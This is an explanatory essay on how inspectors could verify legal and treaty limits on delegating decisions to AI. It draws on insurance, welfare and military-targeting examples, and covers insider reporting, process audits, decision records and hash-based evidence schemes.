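# Organizational audits and insider reporting as ways to verify limits on AI delegation

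## Why technical checks rarely show who makes the decisions

Delegation means letting an AI system settle a decision that a person or body had the authority to make. A delegation limit is a rule in a law, contract or treaty that reserves a class of decisions for people or restricts AI's part in them. It governs what a company, agency or armed force (the inspected organization) does with a model it already has, whereas most AI regulation concerns how developers build and test models. The inspector is whoever checks the organization's compliance, and could be a private auditor, a regulator or a treaty body.

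Three invented cases show what such a rule might cover. In the first, a law requires a physician to decide every denial of a health insurance claim. The insurer's model reads each file and drafts the denial, and a physician employed by the insurer approves it. The insurer complies if the physician reads each file and sometimes rejects the draft. But if the physician approves several denials a minute without opening the files, the model is making the decisions, even though each denial carries a physician's name. This is nominal review, in which a person formally approves an AI output without exercising judgement on it.

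In the second case, a statute lets a welfare ministry use software to calculate payments, but only officials may decide to stop them. The ministry's model scores each recipient for suspected fraud, and payments to recipients above a certain score stop after ten days unless an official objects. Usually no official objects, so the payments stop without anyone having decided to stop them. In the third case, a treaty requires a commander to approve each military strike. A model proposes the target, and the commander has twenty seconds to approve or reject it.

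People may want limits on AI delegation so that they have someone to appeal to or hold responsible. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds a broader reason. It argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they could not run without people. Governments need taxpayers, firms need workers, and soldiers and officials can refuse an order. According to the paper, this dependence weakens as institutions hand decisions to AI, without any single step that looks alarming. Competition adds pressure, since a firm that keeps strict human oversight may lose ground to one that gives it up, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. In the outcome the paper warns about, people still vote and hold formal sovereignty while AI systems draft, interpret and carry out the law. The paper lists mandatory human oversight of critical decisions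 among its remedies, but expects such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps because the incentive to get around a limit grows with the value it sacrifices. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the scenario at length, but the point about incentives applies to any limit that sacrifices value, which is why it matters how an inspector would catch a violation.

### What verification of training runs observes

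Research on verifying AI agreements developed around detecting whether someone has trained a forbidden model, not around establishing who makes decisions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, from satellite imagery to inspections of chip factories, and all ten are meant to detect unauthorized training runs or data centers.

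A large training run suits inspection because it occupies thousands of specialized chips for months, draws a lot of electricity, and uses chips from a handful of suppliers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could visit a data center, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody can move them unnoticed. The operator would keep a register of what the chips computed, and a verifier would re-run part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust to see whether the results match. Limits on the network connections between groups of chips can keep those groups from joining in one big training run. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run. Power readings help less, since Scher and Thiergart expect that a determined state could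 make its workloads hard to classify from them.

So the evidence consists of chips, power, network traffic and declared computation. All of it bears on what the machines did.

### Why the method does not transfer

The insurer's model receives a claim file and returns a draft denial. The computation is the same whether the physician then spends ten minutes on the file or approves the draft unread, so an inspector with a perfect record of it, including the file, the model's identity and the draft, could not tell which happened. Harack, Trager and colleagues make the general point in *Verification for International AI Governance* with an example from computer security. A request to find weaknesses in software can be legitimate when a defender makes it and misuse when an attacker does, even though the computation is identical. This dependence on context is one reason they think the use of models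 is harder to regulate than their development.

Scale is a separate problem. Suppose the insurer handles a million claims a year, the model processes 5,000 tokens (word fragments) per claim, and it applies 100 billion parameters to each token. At the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, the year's work comes to

10⁶ claims × 5,000 tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ operations = 10²¹ operations.

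The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk when its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, ten thousand times what the insurer uses in a year. One server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, running at a fifth of its peak speed, would finish that year's work in about a week. Satellites will not find that server. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for reliable satellite detection at roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 such chips, and concludes that the search for hidden capacity becomes intractable as facilities shrink. The thresholds would not apply to the insurer anyway. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the main threshold regimes attach duties to the computing power used to train a model and none to inference, which is running the finished model.

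Technical instruments also cannot measure authority. Whether a denial was really the physician's decision depends on who may override the model, how much time the physician has for each file, and what happens to a doctor who overrides the model often. Weapons inspections have a similar limit. An inspector might confirm that a weapon's onboard AI has no access to the firing mechanism, but Harack and colleagues point out that a remote automated system could still send the signal to fire. The need to stay in contact would restrict the weapon's range and independence, but the inspection would not show that a commander chose the target. They rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and still only to a limited degree after five years of serious effort.

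### How far technical tools could reach

A fair reply is that the tools are young and most were never meant for deployment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) makes the second point about chip-level mechanisms. Harack and colleagues consider rules on data-center computation, including the running of models, unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious work. In one of their designs, the operator makes a cryptographic commitment to the record of every exchange with a model before the verifier chooses which exchanges to examine, so the operator has little chance to alter the ones that matter.

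Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in production. These include verified account identities, signed records of an AI agent's actions, and gates that block an action until it satisfies a policy. But the rating measures availability and assumes that the operator cooperates. Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

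Other engineers are working on ways to record human approval. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes attaching signed data to each action an AI agent takes, including a flag for "a human approved this specific action". Setting the flag requires the approver's own cryptographic signature. An inspector could then tell which actions a person had approved. The welfare ministry, which stops payments when no official objects, would have no signatures to show. However, *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reviewed ten software environments for running agents and found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify.

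Better signatures would not solve the problem of the physician who approves everything, because a signature proves only that the holder of a key pressed the button. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many approval prompts produce mechanical approval, and describes the right number as an unsolved research question. Technical tools may therefore become good at catching delegation in which no person takes part. An organization that expects such a check can easily evade it by keeping a person in the process and giving that person no time to think.

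### Six layers of verification

Verification that relies on people has had less attention than technical verification, but the main framework includes it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three that rely on people. A full version of any one layer could in principle verify an agreement without the others. The last column below extends this scheme to delegation limits, which the paper does not cover.

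| Layer | How it would work | Doubts that Baker and colleagues state | What it might show about delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on AI chips | Chips log traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, untrusted suppliers | Which model ran, and on what input |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Whether the computation matches the declared use |
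| Analog sensors | Instruments such as power meters, with re-running of declared work | Unsolved technical problems, wide margins of error | Roughly how much computation took place |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices | Whether reviewers really review |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie | How staff handle a typical case |
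| National intelligence | Agencies collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial, hard for third parties to verify | Orders or messages that make review a formality |

Baker and colleagues argue that the personnel layers are practical because they are relatively simple and cheap, have precedents in regulation and arms control, and could start early, since they need no new hardware. The technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress. Personnel methods work because large projects are hard to keep quiet. For example, the published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini.

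They call the reliability of these methods unclear. A violator could confine the secret to a small group of trusted people and watch them closely, and automation may reduce the number of people who need to know anything. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective for a wide range of claims, while Harack and colleagues expect verification through personnel to give much less certainty than verification through hardware, because oversight of people does not scale in the same way. These are expert judgements, not measurements, and they concern agreements on AI development and deployment in general.

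Applying these methods to delegation limits requires care, because Baker and colleagues analyze only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and the insurer's single server is far outside that scope. Still, they remark in passing that personnel methods apply widely and would work well for revealing whether most employees follow security practices that plainly affect their daily work. Whether claims reviewers open the files is a similar fact about daily work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) extends the methods to bans on certain kinds of research and cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility.

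Baker and colleagues also doubt that personnel layers would be robust for small deployments, because so few people need to be involved. The same concern applies to delegation, since evidence from insiders is likely to be scarcest where organizations have delegated the most. An insurer with two hundred reviewers who have stopped reading files has two hundred potential witnesses, but it may have only three or four if it dismisses all but one reviewer and has that one approve the whole queue.

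### Four methods and the chance of detection

An inspector checking limits on AI delegation can usefully combine insider reports with three other methods. In an insider report, someone who works for or with the inspected organization discloses a suspected violation. A process audit examines how the organization does the work, for example by comparing the number of decisions with the staff hours available for them. Required records are evidence the organization must store about each decision, covering what the AI proposed, what the person saw and did, and when. In sampling, the inspector selects individual decisions and tries to reconstruct who made them.

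The common yardstick for all four is detection probability, the chance that a check reveals a violation if there is one. When two checks bear on the same violation and fail independently, their probabilities combine as

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If a sample would expose the insurer's nominal review with probability 0.5 and an insider channel would expose it with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of them exposes it is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. This calculation assumes that the two checks are independent, which is a strong assumption. If the audit and the sample both draw on the same falsified log, the second check adds very little to the first.

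Baker and colleagues observe that a violator who wants to avoid being caught will take the route with the lowest detection probability, so the whole regime's detection probability is roughly that of its weakest route. Suppose the insurer can violate the limit through nominal review of recorded denials, with a detection probability of 0.65, or by settling claims in a second system unknown to the inspector, with a probability of 0.1. The insurer will use the second system, so the regime's detection probability is close to 0.1 and would stay there even if the first probability rose to 0.9. Baker and colleagues note an exception when a violator spreads small violations over several routes, because the chance of catching that mixture can be higher or lower than the chance on any single route.

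## Writing a limit that an inspector can test

Checking a limit starts with its wording. If a law requires only that "a human must decide", the organization can choose what counts as deciding, and it will usually choose something that takes little effort.

Suppose the insurer issues 240,000 denials a year, and the law requires a clinician (a physician or another licensed health professional) to decide each one after at least ten minutes' review. This limit is more precise than most real ones, because an inspector can count denials, look up licences and measure minutes. But a clinician could still comply without properly reviewing each case, by opening ten files at once and waiting ten minutes, or by reading the model's summary and never seeing the patient's record.

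### Deciding beforehand or checking afterwards

A drafter must decide early whether the person has to act before the decision takes effect or may review it later. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, found that regulators and researchers use the words "control" and "oversight" loosely, and proposed a distinction. In their scheme, control is operational, takes place before or during a system's use, and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight is either a review of what the system did or work at the level of policy, so it serves mainly to detect and repair failures and to give people reasons to prevent new ones.

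A delegation limit of this kind requires control, meaning that a clinician must agree before a denial goes out. A clinician who rereads a sample of last month's denials, or hears appeals, exercises oversight. Both may be worth doing, but oversight doesn't satisfy the limit because the model has already made the decision by the time anyone looks, and a patient who never appeals gets no human decision.

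Manheim and Homewood also show that the same arrangement can fit either label. Managers can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector as an automated process under outside oversight, or as a single system that includes a person. An insurer could likewise describe its appeals desk as the human part of a combined decision system. It is safer to leave both labels out of the limit and require that the clinician's decision come before the denial, which an inspector can test by comparing two timestamps.

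### What existing wordings let an inspector check

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The word "solely" weakens this limit because, read literally, it exempts any process in which an employee clicks to confirm each output.

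The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The claimant had failed to get a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA kept the factors and their weights secret, and said that its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, firms could escape Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another formally make the decision. The court also read the article as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it, so a regulator need not wait for a complaint.

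The ruling is useful to an inspector because it relies on something measurable rather than on what a bank employee was thinking. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the outcome rested on this finding. An inspector could compute a similar figure for the insurer by counting how often the clinician's decision matches the model's draft. But the court set no threshold for "strongly", and a match rate of 99 percent could mean either that the clinicians are approving everything or that the model is right 99 percent of the time.

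Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mostly regulates the design of high-risk AI systems. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver such a system in a form that lets people understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. An inspector can confirm that the system has a stop button and that the reviewer's screen has a way to reject an output. Whether anyone uses them depends on the deployer, the organization running the system. As Laux and Ruschemeier explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but doesn't mention automation bias.

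The most testable sentence in Article 14 covers a narrow case. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Here an inspector can look for two names and two confirmations. (Police and border agencies can escape the rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.)

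None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as education or asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems in service before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

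The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars health insurers' AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, after reviewing and considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer.

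It gives an inspector several things to check. A health plan must file its review process with the regulator and keep its AI tool open to audit, and the regulator checks compliance during periodic onsite surveys. Every written denial to a provider must also include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so a treating doctor can check the decision by calling to ask what was in the file.

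The section on health plans has three gaps, though. It sets maximum times for a decision (five business days in ordinary cases, 72 hours in urgent ones) but no minimum, so a two-second review would meet the time limits. It covers only decisions that rest at least partly on medical necessity, which gives a plan a reason to cite some other ground. It is also inconsistent about who decides. One paragraph lists the information on which the AI tool must base "its determination", while the next reserves the determination to a clinician. A plan could use the first paragraph to argue that the tool makes the determination and the clinician confirms it.

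The 2024 statement by the United States and China on nuclear weapons may matter as a political commitment, but neither government could use its wording to check the other. According to the White House's account of their meeting in Lima that November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement doesn't specify who must make the decision, what records must be kept or who would inspect them. It also doesn't define where the decision begins, so a leader who approves a launch within three minutes because of an AI system's warning would arguably comply.

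### How empty a formal approval can be

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a system at the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. PxDx flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

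Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures, matches codes without using AI, and runs after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. The point about AI is fair but matters little here, because a doctor signed decisions that software had sorted, and more capable software would leave the doctor in the same position. If a code mismatch really is enough to settle a claim, that is a reason to change the rule requiring a doctor, but it does not excuse signing unread files.

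The military example is more disputed. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One source described spending about twenty seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The magazine reported that the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants, and said that its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. No public record of individual approvals exists that could settle the question. In both cases the number came from insiders or internal documents rather than routine inspection.

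Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, would expect such results. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded from research on human judgement that people largely cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies show that it suits the decision and that evidence supports any human review they plan, and then submit that case to democratic scrutiny.

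Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion from the engineering side. They observe that some automated systems include a person only to meet a requirement and aren't built to respect that person's judgement. An organization therefore has to argue that its arrangement works, not just state that it has a human in the loop. They offer a form for this argument, with entries for what the person does, the conditions that make the arrangement feasible, the ways it could fail and the plan for reviewing it. For the insurer, the possible failures would include boredom, alert fatigue and the slow loss of clinical skill. An inspector could then compare the form with what happens in the office.

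### Whether better-specified review works

The obvious reply to Green is that many of these reviewers could not have reviewed effectively. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that set four conditions for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, command of their own faculties (no exhaustion, for instance) and the motivation to do the job properly. Even a diligent doctor with 1.2 seconds per file fails the knowledge condition.

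Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as something an organization must set up deliberately, by assigning and training people, giving them time and making clear who is responsible for what. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes rarer and less severe. They also warn that poor design can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

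Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists a job like the reviewer's. The groups had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of two sets of 41 student answers, or under fifteen seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. The insurer's limit fits poorly with these approaches because it requires the same minimum for every denial. However, the workshops explored how people experienced the task and what they wanted from an interface, and did not test how many errors people catch with ten minutes per file.

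Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suggest making reviewers justify each decision in their own words and adding steps that force them to think before a high-impact action. They acknowledge the difficulty, reporting that users often accept incorrect AI recommendations and that explanations from the system do not reliably prevent this. Written justifications are also somewhat weaker evidence than they used to be, because a language model can easily write 240,000 different ones.

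A drafter can use these recent works to decide what to ask for. The papers by Gaube and colleagues and by Kasneci and Kasneci are frameworks, and the one by Faas and colleagues reports design workshops, so they don't show that a reviewer who gets all of it will catch the model's mistakes. Green's critique therefore holds against policies that just insert a person, but it is still unclear whether it holds against a limit that guarantees the reviewer time, information and authority.

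### From "a human must decide" to evidence

A drafter can break the insurer's limit into criteria, each with its own evidence. The last column of the table matters as much as the others, because a drafter who knows what shortcut would satisfy a criterion can sometimes rule that shortcut out.

| Criterion | Possible wording | Evidence it leaves | Cheap way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of decisions | Every refusal to pay for or authorize care, in whole or in part, on any ground | List of all claims not paid in full, with reasons | Leave claims "pending" |
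| Named role | A licensed clinician competent in the field, whose name appears on the denial | Licence register, staff list, denial letters | Lend one clinician's login to other staff |
| Information | The clinician reads the provider's request and the patient's record as well as the model's draft | Log of documents opened | Open the documents and scroll |
| Time | At least ten minutes on one file, with no other file open | Start and end times | Leave the file open and do nothing |
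| Power to refuse | The clinician can reject a draft without permission or penalty | Rejected drafts and their outcomes, pay rules, targets | Reject a token few |
| Order of events | The clinician decides before the denial takes effect | Times of decision and of dispatch | Backdate the decision |

Much of this evidence exists only if the law makes the insurer log it.

The limit should define the class of decisions broadly. If it covers denials on any ground, the inspector doesn't have to argue about whether a given denial was really about medical necessity. The drawback is that clinicians will spend ten minutes on duplicate bills and expired policies, and insurers will complain, with some justification. The limit should also prevent insurers from avoiding review by leaving claims "pending", for instance by treating a claim as denied if the insurer has not paid it after a set number of days.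 California's statute deals with part of this problem by covering delays and modifications as well as outright denials.

The reviewer's access to information is easy to overlook. The CJEU noted that a lender generally does not hold the information that would explain a SCHUFA score. An employee who sees only the score can follow or ignore it but cannot review it. A clinician who sees only a model's summary is in nearly the same position, because the clinician cannot see what the model left out.

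The power to refuse is the hardest of the six to judge from records, because nobody knows in advance how many of the model's drafts are wrong. If 2 percent were wrong, attentive clinicians would reject about 4,800 a year, and an inspector who found 40 rejections would want an explanation. Laux and Ruschemeier raise this as a general obstacle to proving automation bias, since someone must know the right answer to say that a reviewer deferred wrongly. They add that a single decision will rarely prove the bias, so an inspector needs many. They think re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much, which leaves experts to examine working conditions, including timestamps that suggest inattention. An inspection could also include slipping some deliberately wrong drafts into the queue, where the right answer is known, and counting how many the clinicians reject.

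Requiring a set rejection rate would be a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier note that measures against automation bias can make reviewers overcorrect. Clinicians who had to reject 2 percent of drafts would reject 2 percent, whether or not those drafts were wrong. The rate is more useful as a reason for an inspector to look closer than as a test for the insurer to pass.

### Bright lines or a standard of meaningful review

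A law that set only bright lines, such as ten minutes, one open file and a licensed clinician, would be easy for an inspector to check, and two inspectors would reach the same answer. The insurer would also know in advance what the law requires. But a clinician could meet every requirement without reading the file.

The alternative is a standard, such as requiring the clinician to give each case "meaningful review" or exercise independent judgement. California's phrase "reviewing and considering" is a standard of this kind, and so is the AI Act's requirement of effective oversight. A standard is much closer to what the legislature wants, and it adapts to the case, since a simple denial may deserve two minutes and a disputed cancer treatment two hours. But a breach is hard to prove, because "considering" happens in someone's head and a clinician who approved a draft after a glance can say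 that the case was clear. Inspectors would have to argue each case on its facts, and an insurer with good lawyers would win many of those arguments.

The bright line is stronger than it looks because it changes the insurer's incentives. Nominal review saves money mainly by saving clinicians' time. If the insurer has to pay for ten minutes per denial anyway, it gains little from leaving the clinician idle, and the clinician might as well read the file. An insurer that still wants the savings has to falsify the times, lend out logins or hide denials. These violations are clearer than careless reading, leave traces in payrolls and computer logs, and generally need the cooperation of people who may talk. Although a ten-minute minimum can't make clinicians think, it can replace a form of cheating that is almost impossible to prove with ones that an inspector has a fair chance of detecting.

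This argument fails where time is not the main cost. In the strike-approval case, a commander held to a twenty-minute minimum would lose the speed that made the system attractive, so there would be intense pressure to get around the rule. The argument also does not address automation bias, since a well-paid clinician with plenty of time may still trust the draft too much.

A sensible draft uses both bright lines and a duty of meaningful review. The bright lines are the minimum, and breaking one is a violation whatever the clinician was thinking. The duty goes further and puts the burden on the insurer to show that its arrangement works, much as Green recommends, as do Manheim and Homewood. For the insurer with 240,000 denials, the inspector would first use records and staff hours to check whether a clinician spent ten minutes on each denial before it went out. Finding out whether the clinicians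 exercised any judgement in that time would take longer, and would depend far more on watching them work and on what they are willing to say.

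## Requiring records of who decided

An inspector who wants to know whether a clinician spent ten minutes on a denial last March needs a decision record, which is evidence about a single decision stored at the time. Insurers already keep a lot of data on claims, but they keep it to pay bills and answer appeals, which may require only a name and a date. A delegation limit therefore usually needs a companion rule about what the organization must store.

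### What a useful record holds

For the insurer, six fields would cover most of what an inspector wants to know.

| Field | What an inspector can infer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI output and model version | How often the clinician departs from the draft, and whether a new version changed the denial rate | Whether the draft was right |
| What the reviewer saw | Whether the clinician had the patient's record or only a summary | Whether the clinician read it |
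| Action taken | Whether the clinician approved, edited or rejected the draft | Why |
| Times | Minutes per file, overlapping files, whether the decision came before the letter | What the clinician did in those minutes |
| Identity | Whether the named person held a licence and was on shift | Who sat at the keyboard |
| Reasons | Whether the explanation mentions facts in the file that the draft left out | Whether a model wrote it |

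The fields are more useful in combination. A clinician's approval of nearly every draft is harder to defend if the clinician opened the patient's record in only one case out of fifty, and so could not have known whether the drafts were good. An inspector can also use the model version to run the same model on the same file and check whether its output is close to the recorded draft.

Real logs often lack this information. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways companies fall short of the EU's AI Act and checks each type against questionnaires about actual systems. The logging failures it lists include records with no operator or time, records that do not link to a model version, and logs that cover only a sample of cases. If a log is partial, the inspector can only pick from the cases the organization chose to keep.

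An inspector also needs to know what power the named person had. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies tend to offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It asks instead for the reviewer's name, that person's authority, the events that trigger intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

### What the AI Act makes organizations log

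The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that a high-risk AI system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have three purposes: to identify situations in which the system becomes risky or changes substantially, to help the provider monitor it after sale, and to help the deployer monitor its operation. These purposes do not include showing that a person made a given decision.

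Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems choose which fields to log, and the appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on that choice. A provider could arguably comply by logging inputs, outputs and errors without recording any reviewer.

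The retention rules are also modest. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same minimum for providers. If the insurer deleted its logs after six months and an inspector came once a year, the records of about 120,000 of its 240,000 denials would be gone. An insurer that rents its model from another company may also control only part of the log.

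The European Union's 2026 amending regulation did not change the wording of these three articles but postponed them along with Article 14. It also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26, which could still specify how to log human review. Within its remit, the EU's AI Office will be able to order companies to retain any data the office considers necessary, though such an order can't recover information that was never logged. The office will also be able to fine companies that supply incomplete or misleading information.

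### Proving human control of weapons after the fact

The most detailed scheme for proving that a person decided comes from arms control. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) start from the problem that the same armed drone can attack under remote control or on its own, and that switching between the two may require only a software change. Armed forces would not let foreign inspectors read the code. Even if they did, they could load a different version soon after the inspectors left, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*.

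The two physicists therefore gave up on proving that a weapon cannot act alone, and proposed instead that a state be required to show afterwards that a person controlled each attack. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post written with Altmann, argues that a requirement of human control may be verifiable even if a ban on autonomous weapons is not. The same approach helps with limits on AI delegation, because the organization has to show that a person made the decision and the inspector no longer has to prove that the model did.

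The control station would record the video and data on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The recording would run from just before target selection until shortly after the order to fire. The weapon would separately record the shot and its time. The state would keep both recordings.

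A device at the console would then compute a hash of the recording. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed, public procedure produces from a file. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character of the file gives a different one. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or, in practice, make another file that gives the same string. Someone who holds only the hash therefore can't read the recording, but can check later whether a file is the original.

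Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to inspection. It would store the hash with the time of the command and send both to a similar box on the weapon, which would show that the console and the weapon were in contact. The console's time must be earlier than the weapon's for the command to have caused the shot. A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand. Inspectors from a treaty body would collect the hashes during visits or over a secure channel.

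Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the treaty body would request some of the originals, compute their hashes and compare them with the earlier ones. Under the 2013 proposal, it would do so only when there was evidence of a violation. The 2014 post added a possible quota of random requests, and Altmann now proposes choosing at random or on challenge. Random requests are an improvement because a state that expects questions only about suspicious attacks can be careless about the rest.

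Nobody has tested the scheme with real weapons. Altmann expects its cost to be negligible, since armed forces already record remote attacks. He regards political will as the main problem, but says researchers still need to study systematically how states might cheat. The 2013 paper concedes that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and aims only for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

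For the commander with twenty seconds to approve a strike, the recording would show how little time there was and what was on the screen, which is much more than a signature would show. Gubrud and Altmann would also require commanders to hold fire unless they have enough information to tell combatants from civilians independently of the machine's assessment. An inspector could see whether the screen showed that information, but not whether the commander thought about it.

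### The same scheme at an insurer

The insurer's version needs no cameras and could work as follows.

1. When a clinician decides a claim, the insurer's software assembles the six fields, adds a long random number and computes a hash of the whole record.
2. The software sends the hash to the regulator within minutes, and the regulator's server stamps it with the time of arrival.
3. The system that prints denial letters refuses to print one without a hash. It puts the hash on the letter and logs the time of dispatch.
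4. The insurer keeps the full record, including the medical details.
5. Some weeks later, the regulator picks 200 hashes at random, adds any that patients have complained about, and demands the originals within a few days.
6. The regulator computes the hashes again and compares them. A missing or altered record is a violation in itself.

Without the random number, someone who knew the patient and the date could hash the few plausible versions of a short record until one matched. The letter serves the same purpose as the box on the weapon, by fixing the order of events and giving someone outside the insurer a copy of the hash. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so a year's worth would fill less than 8 megabytes.

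Suppose the insurer hears that an inspection is coming and finds that thousands of its reviews lasted two seconds. A database administrator could change the recorded times to ten minutes in an afternoon, but any changed record the regulator requested would then fail the comparison with its hash. To pass, the insurer would have had to falsify the times as it went along, before knowing which records the regulator would request.

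In the adaptation, the insurer's own software would assemble the records, so the insurer would control what went into them. The weapons scheme tries to avoid this weakness by having inspectors check that the glass boxes work and sit in the right place. A regulator could require recording software that it has inspected, but that would cost more, and the software would need a fresh check after each update.

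### Integrity, completeness and truth

A hash can reveal whether anyone has altered a record since the insurer sent the hash outside the company. It can't reveal earlier changes, so the insurer should send each hash within minutes rather than in a monthly batch.

The records given to the inspector are complete if they include every decision the limit covers. If the insurer settles another 30,000 claims in a second system that computes no hashes, the 240,000 hashes in the main system will still match. Numbering the hashes would expose a deletion from the series, but not a decision that never entered it. The weapons scheme does a little better because the box on the weapon detects the shot independently, so the inspector could spot a shot with no matching command. That works only for registered weapons with working boxes. To find denials that have no record, the inspector needs data from outside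 the insurer, such as hospitals' lists of unpaid claims.

A record is true if it describes what happened. Records made with a borrowed login, or by software that enters ten minutes for every review, are false from the start, as records were in several accounting frauds. Checking hashes won't reveal this, because a matching hash only shows that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed.

Hashes still make lying harder. An insurer that has submitted hashes of invented times can't change those times later, when the inspector produces payroll data showing that the clinician was on holiday. Inventing the times as the decisions come in also takes software, and the engineers who write it will know what it does.

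### Inferring autonomy from outside

Requiring records doesn't work if a state refuses to keep them or hand them over. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes looking for signs of autonomy in weapons' behavior and remains. For example, a drone may react faster than any person could. Hundreds of drones that adjust to events together probably don't each have an operator, although drones on preprogrammed routes can look similar from a distance.

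Armies now lose drones in great numbers, and the wreckage provides more evidence. Investigators may recover flight logs, images and components. A drone that apparently has no way to receive remote commands very likely operated on its own. A chip designed for AI is weak evidence of autonomy, but Kallenborn considers its absence strong evidence that the drone was not autonomous. Military drones may encrypt their data or self-destruct, and investigators lack the reference copies of their software that they have for many commercial models. Kallenborn expects examining wreckage to deter the worst uses, but not every use.

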